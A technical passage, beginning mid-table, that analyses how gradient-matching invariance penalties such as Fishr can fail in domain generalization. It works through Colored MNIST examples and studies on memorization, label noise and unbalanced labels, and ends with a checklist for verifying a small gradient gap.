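| 90% and 80% | 0.09 and 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 85% and 85% | 0.1275 and 0.1275 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 60% and 45% | 0.24 and 0.2475 | 0.0075 | 0.15 |

When colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both domains, the training data contain no sign that colour is unreliable. Losses, gradients and Hessians match across the domains. A model that uses both colour and shape has a lower loss than one that uses only shape, and both have a penalty of zero, so no value of $\lambda$ makes the shape-only model score better. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona et al., 2022) gives a guarantee for learning an invariant classifier that holds only if the strength of the spurious correlation differs between the two training domains by more than a set amount,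 because otherwise the domains could not be told apart.

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) show in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that features can match across training domains and still differ on an unseen one. They gave each domain of a Colored MNIST variant its own random colours and checked whether a linear classifier could tell from a network's features which domain an image came from. For almost every training method, including ERM, the classifier couldn't tell the training domains apart but could recognize the unseen domain. The error on the unseen domain was usually above 80%. They compared features rather than gradients, but gradients from the training domains have the same limitation.

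Fixing this requires new information. One source is pairs of inputs that differ only in something the model should ignore, such as the same bird against two backgrounds. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the features of one member of each pair from those of the other, finds the directions in which these differences are largest, and removes those directions before training the head. If the features are colour and shape, red and green copies of the same digit differ by 2 in colour and by 0 in shape. That pair identifies colour as the feature to remove, even if colour is 85% reliable in every training domain.

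On paired versions of Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, this step raised average accuracy under distribution shift for all eight training objectives that Bai and colleagues tried. But the pairs have to cover every kind of variation that matters. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object are misleading, using pairs for both worked better than using pairs for only one. Noisy pairs can also cause the method to remove useful features.

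The row with 90% and 10% is a different kind of failure, because the training data do contain the evidence but the gradient variance of the colour weight does not show it. Colour is right nine times out of ten in one domain and wrong nine times out of ten in the other, yet the gradients have the same spread around their mean in both. The gradient variance of the bias does differ. If the model is 85% confident in colour, it is 0.0925 in the first domain and 0.6525 in the second. The mean gradients of the colour weight also differ, by 0.80.

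With only these two domains, colour would be right half the time on average, so using it would not reduce the ERM loss. With two domains at 90% and one at 10%, colour would be right 63% of the time. In that case, a colour-only model would have a colour-weight variance of 0.09 in all three domains, but bias variances of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.37. Fishr normally includes the biases in its penalty, so the matching variances would mainly mislead someone who inspects only the other weights.

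### Networks that fit every training example

A network that fits every training example has almost no gradient variance to compare, whichever feature it relies on. Suppose a network relies on colour but has memorized the exceptions, so it assigns 99% probability to the correct label of every training image. Its gradient variances are the same as those of a network that relies on shape and has memorized its own exceptions.

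Memorized exceptions don't help on new images from the same domains. If the colour network assigns 99% probability to the label that colour predicts on those images, the bias variances are 0.098 and 0.196, a clear gap. A gap that is near zero on the training images but not on held-out ones suggests this failure.

Wald and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for linear classifiers, fitting every training example can rule out invariance. In their model, an example with label $y=\pm1$ consists of an invariant signal $y\mu_c$, a spurious signal $y\theta\mu_s$ and random noise. The number $\theta$ varies by domain and can take any value from −1 to 1. They judge a classifier by its error in the worst possible domain.

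The argument is easiest to follow when $\theta$ is 1 in the first training domain and 0 in the second. If there are far more features than examples, the part of a classifier that affects its predictions in new domains is essentially a weighted sum of the training examples, $w=\sum_i\beta_iy_ix_i$. The noise in different examples is almost unrelated, so to fit an example by a clear margin, the classifier roughly needs a positive weight $\beta_i$ on it. Every example from the first domain also contributes some of the spurious signal. If $r_s$ and $r_c$ are the lengths of $\mu_s$ and $\mu_c$, the classifier responds to the two signals in the ratio

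$$\frac{\langle w,\mu_s\rangle}{\langle w,\mu_c\rangle}\approx\frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{domain 1}}\beta_i}{\sum_i\beta_i} .$$

Invariance requires the upper sum to be zero, which is impossible if all its weights are positive. With 800 examples in the first domain, 100 in the second, equal weights and a spurious signal twice as long as the invariant one, the ratio is about 3.6. If the ratio is at least 1, the two signals cancel in some domain, and the classifier does no better than guessing there. The ideal invariant classifier also fits the training data in this setting, but no method can use those data to distinguish it from all the other classifiers that fit.

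In simulations, Wald and colleagues trained models with IRM, V-REx, CORAL and other penalties while increasing the number of features. The penalties clearly improved on ERM when there were few features, but the advantage faded when there were many and every method fitted the training data perfectly. They did not test Fishr, but the theorem covers any method whose linear classifier separates the training data by a clear margin. Fishr's success on Colored MNIST doesn't contradict the theorem, because those networks classified only about 70% of their training images correctly.

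Their remedy first trains one classifier per domain on half the data, then uses the other half to combine the two classifiers' outputs under an invariance constraint. The second stage fits only two numbers, so it cannot memorize anything. On Waterbirds, they used a similar procedure with a fairness penalty meant to equalize the rate of missed positives between backgrounds. In ordinary training, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features. In the two-stage version, it reduced the difference in missed-positive rates by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

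### Small features and large head weights

A network can also lower the penalty without changing any prediction, because gradient variance depends on the scale of the features. If the colour-only network halves its colour feature and doubles the colour weight, that weight's part of the Fishr penalty falls from 0.0012 to 0.00008.

The bias has no feature to shrink, so its part stays at 0.0012 and the total cannot fall below that. This limit matters less in a real network. Only seven of the thousands of weights in the PACS head are biases, so almost all of the penalty can be reduced by shrinking features. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, partly discourages this, because doubling the head's weights quadruples their contribution to the weight-decay term.

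Logging the average size of the features and of the head's weights can reveal the effect. If the features shrink and the weights grow while the loss stays the same, the drop in the penalty is little evidence of invariance. Dividing each weight's gap by its average variance removes the effect. For the colour weight, this relative gap is 0.56 both before and after the rescaling.

### The features at the start of training

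A low gap can also mean that the network has learned very little, like the model that always answers 50%. If a network has not yet learned to recognize shape, a penalty can push it towards that state, so the result depends on which features the network has learned when the penalty starts.

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, measured this on Colored MNIST. They compared random starting weights, weights from some epochs of ERM, and weights from a procedure they call Bonsai. Bonsai trains one network, divides the training images into those it gets right and those it gets wrong, and trains another network to do well on both groups. The second network must therefore find features that the first one missed. A final network then learns to reproduce the predictions of both. The table gives accuracy on the domain with reversed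 colours:

| Starting point | ERM | V-REx | IGA (2020) | Fishr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 27.3% | 53.1% | 51.8% | 53.9% |
| After training with ERM | 27.3% | 69.3% | 50.7% | 69.2% |
| Bonsai features | 43.4% | 70.3% | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| Bonsai features, frozen | 35.6% | 69.9% | 70.0% | 69.4% |

A network trained on images without colour reached 72.1%. Fishr's accuracy varied by about 16 points depending on the starting point, but Fishr and V-REx never differed by more than one point. All these scores benefit from tuning on the test domain, including tuning how long to train with ERM first. Across the nine methods in the study, too many epochs of ERM could lower the final accuracy by more than 20 points.

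The last row also shows that predictions can follow shape most of the time even when the gap is not zero. With frozen features, colour still reaches the head, so some gap must remain at the weight on colour.

Zhang and colleagues then started six methods, including Fishr, from a network that already used only shape, and applied the largest penalty weight in their search. Training pulled the networks back towards colour. Some drift is unavoidable with such a penalty because, when the head ignores colour, a tiny colour weight lowers the loss in proportion to its size but raises the penalty only in proportion to its square. In the colour-and-shape head with $\lambda=1{,}000$ and the other weights fixed, the colour weight settles at about 0.2, compared with 1.1 for shape.

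At $\lambda=100{,}000$, the largest value they allowed for Fishr, it would settle at only about 0.003, so the drift in the experiment must have another cause. Zhang and colleagues mention that the constraints may also have solutions that use colour.

On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals, the features mattered more than the penalty. When tuned on held-out images from the training hospitals, ERM scored 66.6% from its usual initialization and 78.2% on frozen Bonsai features. IRM and V-REx scored 78.0% and 77.9% on the same features, so their penalties did not improve accuracy. The experiment did not include Fishr. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) agrees that a network should learn all potentially useful features before a penalty is applied, because the penalty is unlikely to improve poorly learned features.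 But it describes Bonsai as unstable and computationally intensive, since Bonsai trains whole networks several times and can lose useful features.

### Label noise and hard examples

Noisy labels are the easiest way to produce false alarms. Suppose 25% of the labels are wrong in one hospital's data and 10% in another's, and a model uses only shape. The centred variance of the shape weight is $0.75\times0.25=0.1875$ in the first domain and $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ in the second. If colour agrees with the recorded label 85% of the time in both domains, the penalty is zero for a colour-only model and about 0.005 for the shape-only model, so Fishr would push the network towards colour.

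Strictly speaking, shape is not invariant here, because its relation to the recorded label differs between the domains. A developer would still want this feature, because its relation to the *correct* label is the same in each domain. The developer can fix the problem by having experts relabel a random sample from each domain and then computing the gap again.

A gap can also appear when the relation to the recorded label is exactly the same. Suppose there are two kinds of image. On easy ones, the invariant feature predicts the label with 90% accuracy, and on hard ones with 60%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has a mean squared error of 0.09 on easy images and 0.24 on hard ones. If easy images make up 80% of one domain and 20% of the other, the bias variances are

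$$0.8\times0.09+0.2\times0.24=0.12,\qquad 0.2\times0.09+0.8\times0.24=0.21 .$$

This gap of 0.09 is larger than the gap from colour, even though the model is perfect. The mean gradient of the bias is zero in both domains, so the between-domain variance does not give the same false alarm for the bias.

The model's own confidence can help to separate these cases. If its probabilities are right, its mean squared error should equal the average of $p(1-p)$. The useful quantity is how far each domain departs from that expectation:

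| Model | Mean squared error | Expected from confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-only, 90% and 80% agreement | 0.093 and 0.163 | 0.128 and 0.128 | −0.035 and +0.035 |
| Invariant, unequal shares of hard images | 0.12 and 0.21 | 0.12 and 0.21 | 0 and 0 |
| Shape-only, 25% and 10% wrong labels | 0.193 and 0.096 | 0.144 and 0.144 | +0.049 and −0.049 |

The correction keeps the test from wrongly flagging a model because one training domain had more hard images. The test still wrongly flags a model when label noise differs between domains, because the effect looks the same as that of a spurious feature until someone checks the labels.

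Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, demonstrate the problem of hard examples on Colored MNIST by making some digits noisier than others and giving each domain a different mix of digits. In a simplified version with only two features, when both domains had the same mix, the V-REx penalty was 0 for a model that used the digit and 0.0054 for one that used colour. When the mixes differed, the penalties were 0.0011 and 0.0004, so the penalty wrongly favoured the colour model. They did not test Fishr, but Fishr's penalty on the bias compares squared errors and has the same weakness.

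Their remedy multiplies each example's loss by how common its invariant features are in the *other* domain. In the example above, easy images then count for $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ in both domains, and hard ones for $0.2\times0.8=0.16$, so the weighted errors match. The table shows accuracy on images, with model selection on the test domain:

| Method | Same mix of digits | Different mix of digits |
|---|---|---|
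| ERM | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1% | 74.7% |

But the weights depend on the invariant features, which the method is trying to find. So Wong and colleagues alternate between estimating the weights and learning the features, with no guarantee that this converges. On five real datasets, their method averaged 62.5% and ERM averaged 62.0%.

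### Unbalanced labels

Hemati and colleagues changed the balance of labels instead. In their unbalanced Colored MNIST, 95% of the images in each training domain have one label and 5% have the other. The common label must differ between the domains, because ERM was right on only 86.4% of the training images and could have reached 95% by always guessing a shared one. Test accuracy fell sharply for every penalty:

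| Method | Balanced labels | Unbalanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| IRM | 65.6% | 14.3% |
| V-REx | 67.2% | 35.1% |
| Fishr | 69.5% | 35.5% |
| Hessian-gradient product | 69.4% | 30.0% |
| Hutchinson | 74.0% | 47.7% |

Under this shift, the digit's shape does not meet the definition of an invariant feature. A digit that looks like label 1 has that label 98% of the time in the domain where label 1 is common, but only 14% of the time in the other.

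Results from the small models suggest how this affects the gradients. Refitting the colour-only model to the unbalanced data lowers its Fishr penalty from 0.0025 to 0.0009, which weakens the evidence against colour. A shape-only head still has no variance gap, but its mean bias gradients are now −0.34 and +0.34 because it predicts each domain's common label too rarely. The between-domain variance of the mean gradients is 0.114 for shape and 0.057 for colour, so matching the mean gradients alone would favour colour.

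Hemati and colleagues kept the penalty settings from the balanced task, and retuning them might recover some of the loss. A more direct remedy is to give both labels equal influence within each domain when computing the variances. For the colour-only model, this restores the gap of 0.07. It works only if each domain has enough examples of its rare label for a stable estimate, but a domain of 25,000 images still has 1,250 such examples when the rare label makes up 5%.

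### When invariant features are not enough

A model may perform poorly even if a small gap correctly indicates that it uses only invariant features. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the target is $y=x_1+cx_2+\text{noise}$, and $c$ is $+1$ in some domains and $-1$ in others. The only invariant predictor is $x_1$. If $x_2$ and the noise have equal variance, discarding $x_2$ doubles the expected squared error. Applying the invariance method separately to the domains with $c=+1$ and those with $c=-1$ would keep $x_2$ and still remove spurious inputs. But this requires knowing how to group the domains, because the number of possible groupings grows exponentially with the number of domains.

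Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) generalize this argument in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*. If an unstable feature contains information about the label that the stable ones lack, the best predictor in any domain uses both. In the reversed-colour domain, for instance, a model that accounted for the reversal could reach a loss of 0.28, compared with 0.56 for shape alone. However, the argument concerns the best predictor for each domain separately. A single model trained at 80% and 90% agreement would use colour in the wrong direction in the new domain.

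Diaz and colleagues train a network to outline organs, vessels and tumours in three-dimensional scans. They give it the original image together with features from a frozen network, which change little between scanners and types of scan. During training, they hide randomly chosen inputs so that the network they are training cannot rely on the image alone. They score the outlines from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. On validation data from six datasets, using the image and the stable features together beat using the stable features alone by 0.5 to 5.9 points, with the best rate of hiding for each dataset. They did not compare this combination with a gradient penalty.

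Results on Camelyon17 support the same conclusion. Galstyan and colleagues found that as training made the features of different hospitals harder to tell apart, the features often became worse at separating tumour from healthy tissue in unseen hospitals. Freezing a pretrained network, whose features could still be used to identify the hospital, lowered ERM's error in the test hospital from 28.7% to 7.7%. The researchers could not establish that invariance had caused the decline in performance, because ERM also became more invariant during training.

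### The theoretical case for gradient matching

The most general argument in favour of gradient matching comes from Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*. They treat the $m$ training domains as random draws from a larger population of domains, with the test domains drawn independently from the same population. Let $L_s$ be the model's average loss over the training domains, $L$ its average over the whole population, and $M$ the largest possible loss. They prove that

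$$\Pr\big(|L_s-L|\ge\epsilon\big)\le\frac{M}{m\,\epsilon\sqrt2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{I(W;D_i)}+\frac1\epsilon\,\mathbb E\,\big|L_D-L\big| .$$

The mutual information $I(W;D_i)$ measures how much information the final weights $W$ contain about training domain $D_i$. It is at most the sum of the information contained in each training update. If the gradients have the same distribution in every domain, the updates contain no information about which domains the model was trained on, and the first term is zero. Unlike the argument from curvature, this one doesn't require a common minimum or a bowl-shaped loss.

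The second term is the average difference between the loss in a single random domain, $L_D$, and the population average. Matching gradients does not control this difference, so Dong and colleagues limit it by also matching features across domains. They conclude that gradient matching alone is insufficient. Their combined guarantee includes the lowest achievable error, multiplied by at least $8/\epsilon$. On Colored MNIST, if shape is the best feature available, that error is 25%, so the bound on the probability is never below 2 and is uninformative, since a probability cannot exceed 1. It is also doubtful that a domain with reversed colours comes from the same population as two domains in which colour usually predicts the label correctly.

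The theorem requires the whole distribution of gradients to match, while Fishr matches only the variances. Different distributions, such as a normal and a uniform, can have the same mean and variance. Dong and colleagues therefore sort each weight's gradients within each domain and match them across domains in order, starting with the smallest. This would detect the reversal from 90% to 10%, because with ten images per domain, eight of the ten sorted colour gradients would differ by 1.

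In practice, the more complete match brings a modest gain. With tuning on the test domain, their method averaged 71.2% on DomainBed and Fishr averaged 70.8%. Most of the difference came from Colored MNIST, where their method scored 72.0% and Fishr 68.8%. Small batches limit any attempt to match gradients more completely. Dong and colleagues show that when the gradients have at least two more entries than the batch has examples, infinitely many different domains are consistent with the same batch. A typical batch has 32 images per domain, far fewer than the weights in the PACS head.

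### Checking a small gap

Before relying on a small gap, a developer can check for most of these failures:

1. Freeze the model and compute the gap on held-out images from each training domain, using thousands of images if possible. Compare it with the gap between randomly mixed groups of the same size, to see how much is noise.
2. Look at the loss and the size of the variances. If the variances are tiny on training images and much larger on held-out ones, the network has memorized its data. If the loss is close to that of guessing, it has learned too little.
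3. Divide each gap by the average variance, and look at the biases and the mean gradients as well as the variances. This guards against shrunken features and reversed correlations.
4. Give the labels equal weight within each domain, and subtract the squared error that the model's confidence would lead one to expect. If a gap appears or disappears, find out why before changing the model. Relabel a sample if the domains may differ in label noise.
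5. List the features that could plausibly fail in the new domain, and measure how strongly each one predicts the label in every training domain. If a feature is equally predictive in all of them, the gap contains no information about it.
6. Change each suspect feature and keep the rest of the input the same, for example by recolouring the digits or replacing the background. Every answer of the colour-only model changes when red and green are swapped, while none of the shape-only model's answers do.
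7. Label some examples from the place where the model will run, and measure its accuracy there. Keep these examples out of tuning, or the result will be too optimistic.
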